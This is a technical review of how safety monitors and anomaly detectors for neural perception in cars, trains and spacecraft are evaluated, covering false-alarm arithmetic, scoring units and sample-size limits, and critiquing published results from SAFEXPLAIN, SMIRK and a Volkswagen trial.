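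| | Anomalous frames | Normal frames | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alarm | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| No alarm | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are true. In general, with detection rate d, false-alarm rate f and a share π of anomalous frames, the precision is

$$P(\text{anomaly}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or three to four false alarms an hour. Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly help, since it would add only five true alarms to the 10,094.

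The same formula can be used to estimate from a test result how a detector would perform in service. In the softmax test, a precision of 62.3% at 95% detection implies a false-alarm rate of about 57%. If one frame in 10,000 were anomalous, about one alarm in 6,000 would indicate a real anomaly.

*Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, a 2026 audit of surveillance-video detectors, converts its results into false alarms per hour. At 10 frames per second and 90% detection, the median was about 31,900 false alarms out of 36,000 frames, so the detectors were raising alarms almost continuously. Many of the tests used video from a different collection than the training video, but the median was still about 26,400 when both came from the same collection.

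### Frames, events and hazards

Frames are easy to count, but they are seldom the unit that matters. The following invented drive, at 10 frames per second, contains four events. An alarm about a pedestrian must come within 11 frames to prevent a collision, as in the 70 km/h test described earlier.

| Event | Frames | Frames with an alarm | Delay before first alarm | Collision if nobody reacts? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
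| Fog on an empty road | 300 | 297 | 0.3 s | No |
| Pedestrian missed in low sun | 20 | 16 | 0.4 s | Yes |
| Pedestrian missed behind a reflection | 20 | 5 | 1.5 s | Yes |
| Pedestrian missed against a dark wall | 20 | 0 | No alarm | Yes |

The supervisor detects 318 of 360 anomalies, or 88%, when scored by frame, because the long fog event dominates the count. It detects three of four when scored by event. It prevents only one of three collisions when scored by hazard, because the alarm about the reflection comes too late.

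Event scoring can also overstate performance if a single alarm anywhere in the event counts as a detection. A supervisor that raises alarms at random on 1% of frames would have a 95% chance of being credited with detecting a 300-frame event. An event-based detection rate therefore means little without a false-alarm rate and a deadline for detection.

Scoring also depends on when an event begins. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026), which studies faulty sensors, counts an alarm before the onset of a fault as false, even if the sensor fails later. It measures detection delay from the onset to the alarm, and compares methods by average delay and false-alarm rate at a fixed rate of missed faults. Fixing the miss rate is sensible because an average delay usually includes only detected events. In the table above, the average is 0.73 seconds, but it would have fallen to 0.35 seconds if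 the supervisor had missed the reflection altogether.

A detector with a higher AUROC can take longer to raise an alarm. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compares detectors for systems that learn by trial and error. When observations were delayed, the detector with the best AUROC, 0.697, took 323 steps on average to raise an alarm. The fastest detector took 73 steps, but its AUROC was 0.533, close to chance. The slower detector ranked the anomalies better, but its alarm threshold was the highest score in the normal validation data, and many anomalies exceeded that score only late in the run.

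Researchers can compare the timing of a monitor's alarms with that of alarms raised at random moments. In tests with a robot control model, *RESCUE* (2026) found that about 73% of random alarms came too late for an intervention to save the task. On one set of tasks, a trained monitor's timing was no better than random. All 262 failures in the data also ran until a time limit of 220 steps, so a monitor could recognise them just by how long they had lasted.

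### Unfamiliar or wrong?

Every figure so far also depends on what counts as an anomaly. Some researchers want a supervisor to flag unfamiliar inputs, while others want it to flag only the cases in which the network errs. According to *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), the AUROC formula is the same for both targets, and only the labels differ. Four images are enough to show the consequence:

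| Image | Network's answer | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---:|
| Foggy | Right | 0.9 |
| Foggy | Wrong | 0.8 |
| Clear | Wrong | 0.6 |
| Clear | Right | 0.3 |

The AUROC is a perfect 1 if the foggy images count as the anomalies, but only 0.5 (no better than chance) if the wrong answers do.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that safety monitors should not be judged by how well they detect OOD inputs. Their first objection is that the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is unclear. When they brightened photographs step by step, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%, with no obvious point at which the images became unfamiliar. Their second objection is that, as described earlier, unfamiliarity and error do not always coincide. An OOD detector reduces availability without preventing an error when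 it rejects an unfamiliar image that the network reads correctly, and it is working as designed when it accepts a familiar image that the network misreads.

They measured the mismatch by simulating a perfect OOD detector from the known labels of the test images. They paired 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two networks, for 54 scenarios. Even for images of entirely new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases. It did worse on altered images and on images manipulated by an attacker. The choice of target also changed the ranking of six real monitors, so a developer who selected one by its OOD score could pick the wrong one.

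These tests probably understate the problem, because they contain so many unfamiliar images. If a network is wrong on 5% of familiar images and on every unfamiliar one, a perfect OOD detector catches 95% of the errors in a test with equal numbers of both. If only one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, the same detector catches 0.2% of the errors.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is still worthwhile. Hodge and colleagues note that a safety case holds only under its stated assumptions about the system and its surroundings, so operators need to know when those assumptions no longer apply, because a correct answer outside them may be luck. On the brightened photographs, where the network was 80.4% accurate, error-based scoring would count four in five alarms as false, yet no car should rely on a network that misreads one image in five. Guérin and colleagues themselves mention that a drop in accuracy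 over a whole set of images would define unfamiliarity more clearly, though this definition cannot be used to classify individual images.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) agree that detectors should look for unfamiliar inputs, but argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that common methods do not measure unfamiliarity. A classifier can be uncertain about a familiar image, and an image that produces unusual values inside the network need not come from a new source. In their analysis, larger models and more training data do not remove this mismatch.

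For a component that can brake a train, monitors should mainly target network errors, because these lead to harm. Engineers should still break the results down by cause. Ferreira and colleagues, who include Guérin, also recommend judging monitors by errors but testing them against every threat identified in the safety analysis. Reports should also define their terms. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) calls an input "out of model scope" if the network's internal values lack the features it normally relies on, whereas Guérin and Dario use the term for inputs the network gets wrong.

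### Safety gained and availability lost

Errors differ in their consequences, since a missed pedestrian on a distant pavement matters less than one in front of the car. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, therefore measure the effect of a monitor on the whole system. Let S be a score for safety and A a score for progress with the task. The subscripts stand for the network alone, the network with its monitor, and an ideal network without errors. Averaged over all test cases, the three measures are:

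$$\begin{aligned}\text{safety gain}&=\overline{S_{\text{monitored}}-S_{\text{alone}}}\\ \text{residual hazard}&=\overline{S_{\text{ideal}}-S_{\text{monitored}}}\\ \text{availability cost}&=\overline{A_{\text{alone}}-A_{\text{monitored}}}\end{aligned}$$

The safety gain plus the residual hazard equals the hazard of the unmonitored network. In the simplest version, S is 0 when the network is wrong and the monitor raises no alarm, and 1 otherwise. A is 0 when the network is correct but the monitor raises an alarm, and 1 otherwise. The safety gain is then the share of all images on which the network is wrong and the monitor raises an alarm.

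The team applied the measures to a simulation in which a pedestrian enters a car's path from between parked vehicles. A monitor checked the image contrast and looked for implausible jumps in the detections, and any alarm stopped the car. The 53 runs included disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun flare.

| Scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Network errors per frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
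| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Counted frame by frame, the monitor caught three quarters of the errors with little downside. But it prevented only about four of eight collisions and cut driving time by 80%. The loss of driving time is partly due to the test rules, which ended the run at any stop, whereas a real car could drive on after a false alarm. However, the simulated car stopped instantly, which made every alarm more useful than it would be on a road.

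The safety gain can be negative. In one drone example, a monitor checks possible emergency landing sites. If it rejects a safe site and no other remains, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor's safety gain was 0.805 when scored by the unsafe sites it rejected, but 0.108 when scored by where the drone landed.

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues used the simplest version of these measures for their three runway monitors. Their images came from LARD, a public dataset made with Google Earth Studio. They kept the 64% of its 12,212 training images that met the stated limits on the landing approach. They trained a small version of the detector YOLOv5 on images of 22 runways and used five other runways to choose settings.

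A predicted box counted as correct only if its overlap with the true box, measured as intersection over union (IoU), was at least 0.7. Under this strict rule, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the 2,212 unaltered test images. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published figures.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Wrong images rejected | Right images rejected |
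|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 23% | 20% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 20% | 19% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 20% | 8% |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 37% | 25% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 48% | 39% |

On unaltered images, the OOD monitor rejected images the network got right and images it got wrong almost equally often, so its alarms, unlike those of the OMS monitor, were practically useless for detecting errors. The three monitors together rejected 41% of the images and achieved a safety gain of 9.7%. Rejecting the same number at random would have achieved 8.2%.

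The experiment also included 15 altered versions of the test set, with five kinds of disturbance at three strengths. The disturbances changed only the images, so the ODD monitor, which reads position and attitude, could not respond. In the thickest fog, the OOD monitor rejected 96% of the images the network got wrong and 94% of those it got right. The monitor thus succeeded at detecting unfamiliar images, but as a way to detect errors it was hardly better than switching the network off. Dario and colleagues consider such rejection acceptable because these conditions are rare. That may be reasonable for a landing aid meant for clear daylight, but not for a train that has to run in fog.

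The OOD monitor was not reliable against every disturbance either, which an average over all of them would have hidden. With a medium-strength frosted-glass effect, it rejected 16% of the images the network got wrong and 22% of those it got right. The network's error rate had almost doubled, but the monitor's four image statistics had evidently not changed enough to trigger more rejections.

### What a small sample can prove

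A perfect result in a few trials leaves room for a high miss rate. If a supervisor misses a share p of anomalies, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that gives this result at least 5% of the time is the upper limit at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a detector misses no anomalies in 30 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is 9.5%, or about one anomaly in ten. One miss in 30 trials raises the limit to almost 15%. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, engineers need 299 trials without a miss.

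The trials must be independent, but 30 frames of the same pedestrian are closer to one trial than to 30. The runway test had an average of 28 images per runway. If results for the same runway have a correlation of 0.5, the 2,212 images give about as much information as 150 independent ones. *RESCUE* resamples whole groups of related trials when it estimates uncertainty, because its many test variants came from only ten basic tasks.

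Small samples also make false alarm rates uncertain. With five normal runs, a new normal run has a one-in-six chance of exceeding even a threshold set at the highest score. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), a study of robot monitors, had only five normal runs on real hardware. It concluded that these could not support a threshold for 10% false alarms and reported no real-world false alarm rate. The uncertainty is smaller with thousands of images, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) still found that correcting for sample size, at 99% confidence, lowered the AUROC by roughly 1 to 2%.

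Running more trials does not solve the problem of choosing which trials to run. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) argues that nobody has a representative sample of everything unfamiliar. Researchers can therefore measure false-alarm rates and compare detectors, but cannot give an absolute detection rate for unknown inputs. Simple checks on known conditions are an exception. For example, if half of all out-of-scope cases arise because a car has left Germany, and its navigation system detects this 99% of the time, that check alone catches 49.5% of the cases.

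Such evidence falls far short of what safety standards require. For a safety function that works continuously, IEC 61508 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours at the lowest integrity level, per 10 million hours at the second-highest and per 100 million hours at the highest. Demonstrating the second-highest level by driving alone would take one vehicle about 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, or roughly 3,400 years. Engineers also cannot simply use a neural network's error rate in the standard's calculations, because these concern random hardware failures. The standard addresses design errors through rules for the development process.

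Stress tests shorten the time, but they provide only part of the evidence. Suppose a network overlooks a person in a train's path once in 10,000 hours, and each error causes a collision unless the supervisor intervenes. Thirty trials without a miss by the supervisor would support a claim of about one collision per 100,000 hours, which is at the very edge of the lowest level. Reaching one per 10 million hours requires a miss rate below 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 independent trials without a miss to show. The assumed rate of one error in 10,000 hours also needs evidence, which stress tests cannot provide because the engineers decide how often each anomaly occurs in them.

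### What a report has to state

A detection rate can be interpreted only if the report also gives:

- the target: unfamiliar inputs, network errors or hazards, with the rule for deciding when the network is wrong;
- the unit: frames, events or whole runs, and the deadline for an alarm to count;
- the threshold, the data used to set it, and whether it stayed the same in every test;
- the false-alarm rate at that threshold, also as false alarms per hour of normal operation;
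- the share of anomalies in the test and the share expected in service;
- the number of independent events, routes or scenes, with a confidence limit;
- separate results for each kind of anomaly, including the worst;
- the network's error rate without the supervisor, and what the vehicle did after each alarm.

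## Results of the SAFEXPLAIN tests in three domains

The three SAFEXPLAIN demonstrators share an architecture, but their developers have published very few results. AIKO reports that the spacecraft system detected every anomaly its engineers introduced, but does not say how many there were. Public descriptions of the car and train demonstrators explain what the systems do but give no detection rates.

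SAFEXPLAIN presented its work in two stages, starting with the Core Demo. HiPEAC's *Making certifiable AI a reality for critical systems* (2025), which announced a webinar on 18 June 2025, describes the demo's applications as three "toy examples". SAFEXPLAIN also uses the word "toy" for the examples in its software release of October 2025. The full demonstrators were due at a public event in Barcelona on 23 September, for which *TRUSTWORTHY AI IN SAFETY-CRITICAL SYSTEMS* announced demonstrations from SAFEXPLAIN and two other European projects. insideHPC reported that the full demonstrators would include scenarios and test suites based on each system's operational design domain (ODD).

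| | Spacecraft (AIKO) | Car (NAVINFO) | Train (IKERLAN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Approach and dock with a satellite | Drive, warn of collisions and brake | Avoid people and obstacles on the track and at the doors |
| Network | Estimates the target's pose from grayscale images | Detects lanes and objects | Detects and locates people and obstacles |
| Supervisor | Supervision and diagnostics, combined with redundancy | A node that checks perception quality and looks for anomalies | Diagnostics in a redundant system, proposed in 2023 |
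| Platform | NVIDIA Orin AGX | CARLA simulator; ported to NVIDIA Orin | NVIDIA Orin, with simulated inputs and outputs |
| Operational tests | A simulated approach; no undisturbed runs reported | Driving in CARLA; no test cases in the release summary | Simulated operation, planned in 2023 |
| Stress tests | Sensor noise, delayed frames, changes to the model | None named in the release summary | None named in the 2023 plan |
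| Figures published | No numbers; "each injected anomaly" detected | None in the release summary | None in the project descriptions |
| Figures missing from these accounts | Trials, false alarms, delays, pose errors | Trials, detection rate, false alarms, delays | Trials, detection rate, false alarms, delays |

One of the project's deliverables set success criteria in advance for each milestone. According to a CORDIS progress report, the partners had met "roughly all requirements" by March 2024 and were correcting small deviations. By then they had also ported all three case studies to the Orin. But the report covers only the first half of the project and doesn't give a result for each criterion.

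As of June 2026, CORDIS listed 13 public deliverables, none of them a final report on a case study. The list is incomplete, because the car demonstrator is also a deliverable but appears only on Zenodo, a public research archive. The most detailed figures from SAFEXPLAIN researchers therefore come from tests of single components, such as the road-sign classifier cascade described earlier, rather than from the demonstrators.

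### The docking demonstration

At the Barcelona event, AIKO simulated a satellite approach in front of an audience and disturbed it with sensor noise, delayed frames and "deliberate model perturbations". The company says the diagnostics detected each of these anomalies. Its account omits the number of trials, the number of false alarms, the time between each disturbance and its alarm, the strength of the noise and the length of the frame delays.

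The number of trials matters most. If the demonstration contained one anomaly of each of the three kinds, a supervisor that misses 20% of anomalies would still have a 51% chance of detecting all of them.

Readers also cannot judge how often false alarms occur without results from undisturbed approaches. AIKO's statement would be true whether the alarm came after 1 second or after 30 seconds, but a spacecraft approaching at 10 centimetres per second would move 10 centimetres closer in the first case and 3 metres closer in the second.

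Of the three disturbances, a delayed frame is the easiest to detect, provided that the camera's timestamps are correct. Weaker noise is harder to detect, so a result reported without a noise level is of little use for judging the supervisor's sensitivity.

The third disturbance is harder to judge because a "model perturbation" could mean several things. If AIKO's engineers changed the stored weights, a checksum could reveal the change before the network processed any images. If they changed the estimated pose, the difficulty of detecting it depends on the size and timing of the change. A sudden jump of 2 metres is physically impossible at that closing speed. But if the estimated distance shrinks by 9 centimetres per second while the true distance shrinks by 10, the motion looks plausible in every frame, and after 100 seconds the target is a metre closer than estimated.

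It is also unclear whether the disturbances occurred separately. If noise and delayed frames overlapped, one alarm could have been counted as detecting both. A log of when each disturbance started, when each alarm occurred and the cause recorded for it would resolve this.

Delaying frames on purpose tests whether the supervisor notices a late frame, but not how often the Orin itself would be late. The project worked on that question separately, and CORDIS lists two papers from 2025 on estimating running times from limited measurements. One, *Detecting Low-Density Mixtures in High-Quantile Tails for pWCET Estimation*, by Manau, Vilardell and colleagues, concerns the probabilistic worst-case execution time, a running time that a program exceeds only with a stated small probability. Such estimates go wrong if the measurements miss a rare kind of slow run.

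AIKO's account doesn't include the network's pose errors either, so readers can't tell which alarms were necessary. Suppose noise raises the position error from 5 to 6 centimetres and the docking mechanism tolerates 10. An alarm would correctly indicate the noise, but retreating would waste propellant. Orientation errors matter too. If the docking port is 1 metre from the target's centre of rotation, a 5-degree error shifts the port's apparent position by almost 9 centimetres.

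According to AIKO, the safety control block assessed throughout the approach whether docking was still feasible. This is the right thing to monitor because it relates the anomalies to the task. A complete result would also include how often the block continued an approach it should have abandoned, and how often it abandoned one it should have continued.

The published evidence shows that AIKO built a docking system whose diagnostics responded to three known kinds of disturbance in a simulation. That is not enough to support the company's conclusion that intelligent and explainable autonomy in space is "a deployable reality". AIKO's longer-term aim is a guidance system in which AI also maps the surroundings, combines several sensors and plans the trajectory, but the demonstration did not test most of these functions.

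### The car in the simulator

NAVINFO's demonstrator is the most openly documented of the three. SAFEXPLAIN released it in September 2025 with a report on the use case, a link to the source code and 14.5 gigabytes of files. The release summary outlines the nodes described earlier but does not list test cases or report results.

Descriptions of the car's task also differ. In 2023, AIoDP described self-driving cars that estimate distances and predict where road users will go. insideHPC wrote in July 2025 that the car version of the Core Demo would support assisted braking, while the release summary describes autonomous navigation. These tasks need different tests because only assisted braking has a driver as backup. Tests of an autonomous car must also cover what happens after the supervisor flags the perception node as unreliable for several seconds.

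The decision node combines information using fixed rules, so a correct alarm may not change what the car does. The supervision node may report poor perception while the rules still select full speed. Counting alarms would then show a success even if the car hit someone. The rules can also hide a failure of the supervision node by braking for an object that a second source reports. Test results should therefore give the supervision node's alarms and the car's behaviour separately.

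These figures are fairly easy to obtain in CARLA, because the simulator holds the true position of every road user and engineers can repeat the same situation with the supervision node on or off.

Consider an invented test of 100 situations that would be dangerous without a correct reaction:

| | No collision with supervisor | Collision with supervisor |
|---|---:|---:|
| No collision without supervisor | 80 | 3 |
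| Collision without supervisor | 12 | 5 |

The supervisor reduces collisions from 17 to 8. It prevents 12 collisions but causes 3 new ones, perhaps by cancelling correct braking. Engineers would need to examine those three, which the totals alone don't show, before accepting the improvement.

The situations have to differ, for example in the pedestrian's clothing, position and speed, because a simulation started with the same settings and random numbers may produce almost the same drive every time.

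### The train

IKERLAN's railway case had the most demanding function, but its results are the least documented. AIoDP reported in December 2023 that the case study would check whether a safety architecture was viable for fully autonomous trains. To avoid buying expensive equipment, IKERLAN simulated the inputs and outputs of its algorithms.

insideHPC describes the railway version of the Core Demo as finding anomalies in signalling or onboard diagnostics. Success at this task would not show that the system can detect a person on the track, because the data and the dangerous errors are different. Neither description includes test results.

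Position estimates need to be scored separately from detections. A train about 3 metres wide extends roughly 1.5 metres to either side of the track's centre. At a distance of 100 metres, an error of 1 degree in the direction to a person shifts their estimated position sideways by about 1.7 metres. The network could therefore detect a person on the track but estimate that they are safely beside it. If a test counts only whether the network detected the person, this result would be recorded as a success, and the supervisor would appear to be correct in not raising an alarm.

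A person in a train doorway is close, so small errors in direction matter less than they do on the track, but the door, a bag or another passenger may hide most of the body. Results for the doors and the track should stay separate, especially since passengers use the doors at every stop, while people rarely stand in front of a moving train.

Simulated outputs also limited what IKERLAN could show. If the stub records a command to keep a door open, the test confirms that the software sent the command, but not that a real door would stop in time or that its controller would accept the command while the door was already closing.

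According to AIoDP, explanations of the network's decisions could provide evidence for certification that the network had learned its task properly, and could add diagnostics while the train runs. These uses call for different tests, because evidence for certification can come from a slow analysis of stored images, but diagnostics on a moving train have to finish before the next braking decision to be useful as an alarm.

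### Attacks and natural anomalies

Unlike the disturbances discussed so far, an adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a network's input, meant to cause a wrong answer. CORDIS lists a 2025 conference paper from the project, *Differentiating Adversarial Attacks from Natural Sensory Anomalies in Object Detection*, by Lowe, Ulan and colleagues. The entry does not include the paper's data or detection rates, so it shows only that the project worked on telling attacks from natural anomalies.

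Failure rates measured with natural anomalies don't carry over to attacks. Suppose a supervisor misses 1% of natural anomalies. Rain and dirt cause those misses only by chance, but an attacker can search for the anomalies it misses and may then cause a miss every time. An attacker can also choose the moment when an error does the most damage.

Telling the two apart is a second step after detecting an anomaly, and errors from both steps accumulate. If a supervisor detects 80% of attacks and correctly labels 90% of those, it identifies only 72% of all attacks. A test that starts with images known to be anomalous measures only the second step. Such a test should also include normal images, because the supervisor will sometimes raise a false alarm and then label a normal image as one kind of anomaly or the other.

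Attacks are probably much rarer than dirty lenses, so attack warnings have low precision, like other alarms about rare events. If one anomaly in 1,000 is an attack and a method correctly labels 95% of attacks and 95% of other anomalies, fewer than 2% of its attack warnings are correct.

The label should therefore have little influence on the vehicle's immediate reaction. If the camera image is unreliable, a train has to slow down whether the cause is mud or sabotage. The label is more useful afterwards. If the cause was mud, the operator has to clean the lens, but a successful attack may also work on every other train with the same network, so the operator would have to investigate the whole fleet.

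The project also looked for ways to counter attacks. CORDIS lists another 2025 paper, *Leveraging image-based transformations to mitigate adversarial attacks in AI-based safety-critical systems*, by Caro, Brando and Abella, who had earlier developed the redundancy scheme with altered images. The two uses of altered images are related, since an attack that works on one version of an image may fail on a slightly altered one. But an attacker who knows which alterations the system applies can account for them, so a fair test has to assume the attacker knows them.

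### What carries over from one domain to another

The published figures can't be used to rank the three supervisors because the demonstrators have no detection measure in common. But the demonstrators use the same computer and much of the same software, so some evidence from one may apply to the others.

Timing checks transfer best between domains because a program that compares an image's age with a limit works the same way whether the image shows a satellite or a train door. If it worked on the Orin in the docking demonstration, engineers have some reason to expect it to work in the train, once they set a suitable limit and check that the other programs on the computer do not delay it. The same is true of the middleware's checks that each node is still running.

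Detectors that learn from images transfer much less well between domains. A VAE trained on grayscale pictures of a satellite has learned nothing about railway platforms, so engineers have to retrain it and set a new threshold. They can reuse the code, but they have to measure the detection rate again. Detecting noise in the docking images is therefore weak evidence that the same method will detect noise in a street scene.

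The network has more authority in the railway plan than in the docking version of the Core Demo, so even identical detection rates would have different consequences.

### What a developer's demonstration can establish

AIKO's single successful run shows that a pose network, diagnostics and a safety control block can work together, and that an introduced disturbance can trigger the diagnostics. This is useful evidence because integration often fails for mundane reasons, such as incompatible message formats or a processor that is too slow.

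A demonstration can't show how often the system works. Developers rehearse, fix the problems they find and then present a version they expect to succeed. This is sensible engineering, but the audience sees only the last run. The engineers may also have tuned the system on the same disturbances they later showed.

Developers have an advantage as testers because they know where a system is weak and can reach internal values that an outsider may not see. Their reports of their own system's failures are especially credible, since they have little reason to invent them. AIKO does not mention any missed anomalies or false alarms in its account, so readers cannot tell what the system's limits are.

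exida Development, the project's functional safety specialist, belonged to the consortium and so shared an interest in the project's success. CORDIS reports that unnamed "relevant entities in the domain" had assessed the project's safety lifecycle positively by March 2024. Their assessment concerned the development process, and although a good process makes mistakes less likely, assessing it does not measure how many anomalies the finished supervisor misses.

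Outsiders could now produce some of the missing figures. The car demonstrator is the best candidate, because its code is public and its dangerous situations are only simulated. An independent team could freeze the released version, write new disturbances without showing them to NAVINFO, and run each situation with and without the supervision node. The spacecraft demonstrator would be harder to test this way without AIKO's network and approach simulation. For the train, an outside team would first need to know which of the two described functions the final demonstrator performs.

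## Results of other tests on cars, trains and spacecraft

Research groups outside SAFEXPLAIN have also built or analysed supervisors for cars, trains and spacecraft. Some have published enough detail to show how many cases their supervisors got wrong and which ones.

### Comparing camera and lidar in a real car

Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, describe a supervisor for automated cars and its first trials in a Volkswagen ID.3. Their design runs several perception networks side by side, for example one for camera images and one for lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Each network produces its own list of objects. A component called the Function Monitor compares the lists in four steps:

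1. It calculates a safe zone around the car from the car's speed, steering angle, braking distance and size.
2. It discards all objects outside this zone.
3. It compares the class, distance and box size that the networks report for each remaining object.
4. It raises an alarm if a difference exceeds a threshold, which engineers derive from the hazard analysis.

The monitor needs the zone because the sensors have different ranges and fields of view, so their full lists would rarely match. Without it, the monitor would raise alarms about distant cars that pose no danger. But the monitor also ignores a disagreement about a child running towards the road until the child is inside the zone.

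If three or more networks are running, a voter can exclude one whose output differs from the majority's, and the car can keep driving. A second component, the Anomaly Monitor, uses autoencoders or similar networks to look for camera images unlike the training data. When it finds one, the car is supposed to switch to a perception program without AI. This program clusters lidar points and fits simple shapes to the clusters, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. A remote operator can step in if the car cannot resolve the problem itself.

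Aslam and colleagues have tested only part of this design. They used two perception networks in the car and drove it through two staged situations in a car park in Clausthal-Zellerfeld, Germany. In the first, a box with a picture of a car on it stood in the road. The camera network classified the box as a truck, while the lidar network did not recognise a vehicle. When the box entered the safe zone, the Function Monitor raised an alarm and the car made an emergency stop.

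Stopping was sensible, since there was a box in the way. But two networks that disagree cannot form a majority, so the test could not show whether the voter excludes the network that is wrong. It also did not show how often the networks disagree about harmless things, such as an advertisement at the edge of the zone.

In the second situation, a person lay in the car's path. The training data contained no one in this position. The Anomaly Monitor raised an alarm and stopped the car. The researchers then retrained the perception network with the recorded data and repeated the scene. This time the network recognised the person, and the monitor raised no alarm.

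The repeat test shows that the cycle of recording and retraining can work, but the network had already been trained on almost the same scene. It might still fail to recognise someone else lying on a different road at dusk. Once the monitor no longer reacts, the car depends on its normal driving function to brake, and Aslam and colleagues do not say whether the car braked.

Aslam and colleagues report "extensive vehicle testing" in their summary, but they describe the evaluation as qualitative and give no detection rates, false-alarm rates or delays. They tested the two monitors separately and did not test the switch to the program without AI. That switch may be the hardest part. A rule for detecting upright cylinders could fail to classify a person whose unusual position triggered the switch, although the program would probably still register a cluster of points on the road. Aslam and colleagues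 plan to measure the complete system's performance on public roads.

### SMIRK and the construction worker

SMIRK, the pedestrian-braking demonstrator described at the start, has never processed a real image, but its developers have published far more figures. Its supervisor is an autoencoder that checks each detected pedestrian. Borg and colleagues first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but replacing a pedestrian with a traffic cone changed the autoencoder's score too little to be detected. They therefore gave it only the area around each detection, stretched to a standard shape.

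If the reconstruction error of this cutout exceeds 0.004, SMIRK rejects the detection and does not brake. The supervisor is meant to prevent braking for objects that are not people, but if it raises a false alarm about a pedestrian the network correctly detected, SMIRK does not brake for that pedestrian.

The simulator offered eight human figures and five geometric shapes. Borg and colleagues divided them up so that each test would contain figures and shapes that were new to the system:

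- Training: a man in casual clothes, a woman in business-casual clothes, a man in business clothes and a cylinder.
- Internal test: a woman in casual clothes, a man in business-casual clothes, a sphere and a cone.
- Final verification: a woman in business clothes, a child, a male construction worker, a cube and a pyramid.

Engineers who had not developed the network carried out the final verification. The results for objects within 80 metres were:

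| | Internal test | Final verification |
|---|---:|---:|
| Images | 105,588 | 158,066 |
| False detections without supervisor | 444 | 330 |
| False detections with supervisor | 13 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians without supervisor | 173 | 210 |
| Missed pedestrians with supervisor | 193 | 2,972 |

In the internal test, the supervisor removed 431 false detections and only 20 correct ones. In the final verification, it removed 307 false detections and 2,762 correct ones, or nine correct detections for every false one. Even this comparison is somewhat generous to the supervisor, because about half of the 330 false detections were children whose boxes the network had drawn inaccurately, and braking for them would have been right. The supervisor did reject every geometric shape.

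All 2,762 wrongly rejected pedestrians were less than 50 metres away. The miss rate at this distance rose from 0.18% to 3.2%, still below the 7% that the requirements allow. However, 2,546 of the rejections (92%) were of the construction worker, compared with 203 of the child and 13 of the woman. This is probably because the worker's clothes looked unlike anything the three training figures wore.

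Each figure appeared in the same 616 scenarios, so about a third of the close images show the worker. The supervisor therefore rejected between 8% and 9% of the worker's close images, which would exceed the 7% limit if it applied to each figure separately. Borg and colleagues work out the requirements separately only for children, whom they call the most troublesome group. Road workers are among the small set of people SMIRK is explicitly designed to detect, but the supervisor treated the worker as an anomaly far more often than the other figures.

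The supervisor also raises the share of five-frame sequences with two or more misses, from 0.13% to 2.3%. The requirement as Borg and colleagues originally wrote it allows no more than 1%, so SMIRK with its supervisor fails it. They count the result as a pass because their results table uses a limit of 3%.

They also tested the complete SMIRK system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a geometric shape, then repeated them with all numerical settings randomly changed by up to 10%. SMIRK never braked for a shape. It braked at the first opportunity in all 25 original pedestrian scenarios but still hit two pedestrians, who started only 15 and 20 metres ahead of the car. SMIRK had detected both, but the car had too little room to stop.

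The construction worker appeared in four of the 25 scenarios, and SMIRK braked for him each time, but four runs are weak evidence that it would do so reliably. SMIRK permanently ignores an object once the supervisor has rejected it, so a single wrong rejection before braking begins can prevent braking. Even if the supervisor had a 9% chance of rejecting the first image of the worker, all four runs would succeed 69% of the time.

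The simulated world was also very uniform. The background hardly changed apart from moving clouds. All pedestrians had one radar signature and all shapes had another, which may have made them easier to tell apart than real objects. Within 10 metres, the autoencoder could not reliably distinguish pedestrians from cylinders, so Borg and colleagues switched it off at that range. They attribute the weakness to a lack of close-up training images. SMIRK is designed only for upright pedestrians, so its requirements would not cover the person lying in the Clausthal car park.

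### A calculated risk for freight trains

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) report a rate of missed obstacles for driverless freight trains that is far below safe.trAIn's target of 1%. The rate comes from calculation rather than testing. The study, led from the University of Bremen, covers trains travelling at up to 120 km/h.

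In this design, the train has three modules, each with two channels. Each channel has its own camera, processor board and power supply. One channel in each module uses a neural network, and the other preferably uses conventional image processing without AI. If either channel detects an obstacle, the module reports it. If both give a distance, the module uses the shorter one. The train brakes as soon as the modules disagree, so it overlooks an obstacle only if all six channels miss it or some other part of the system fails.

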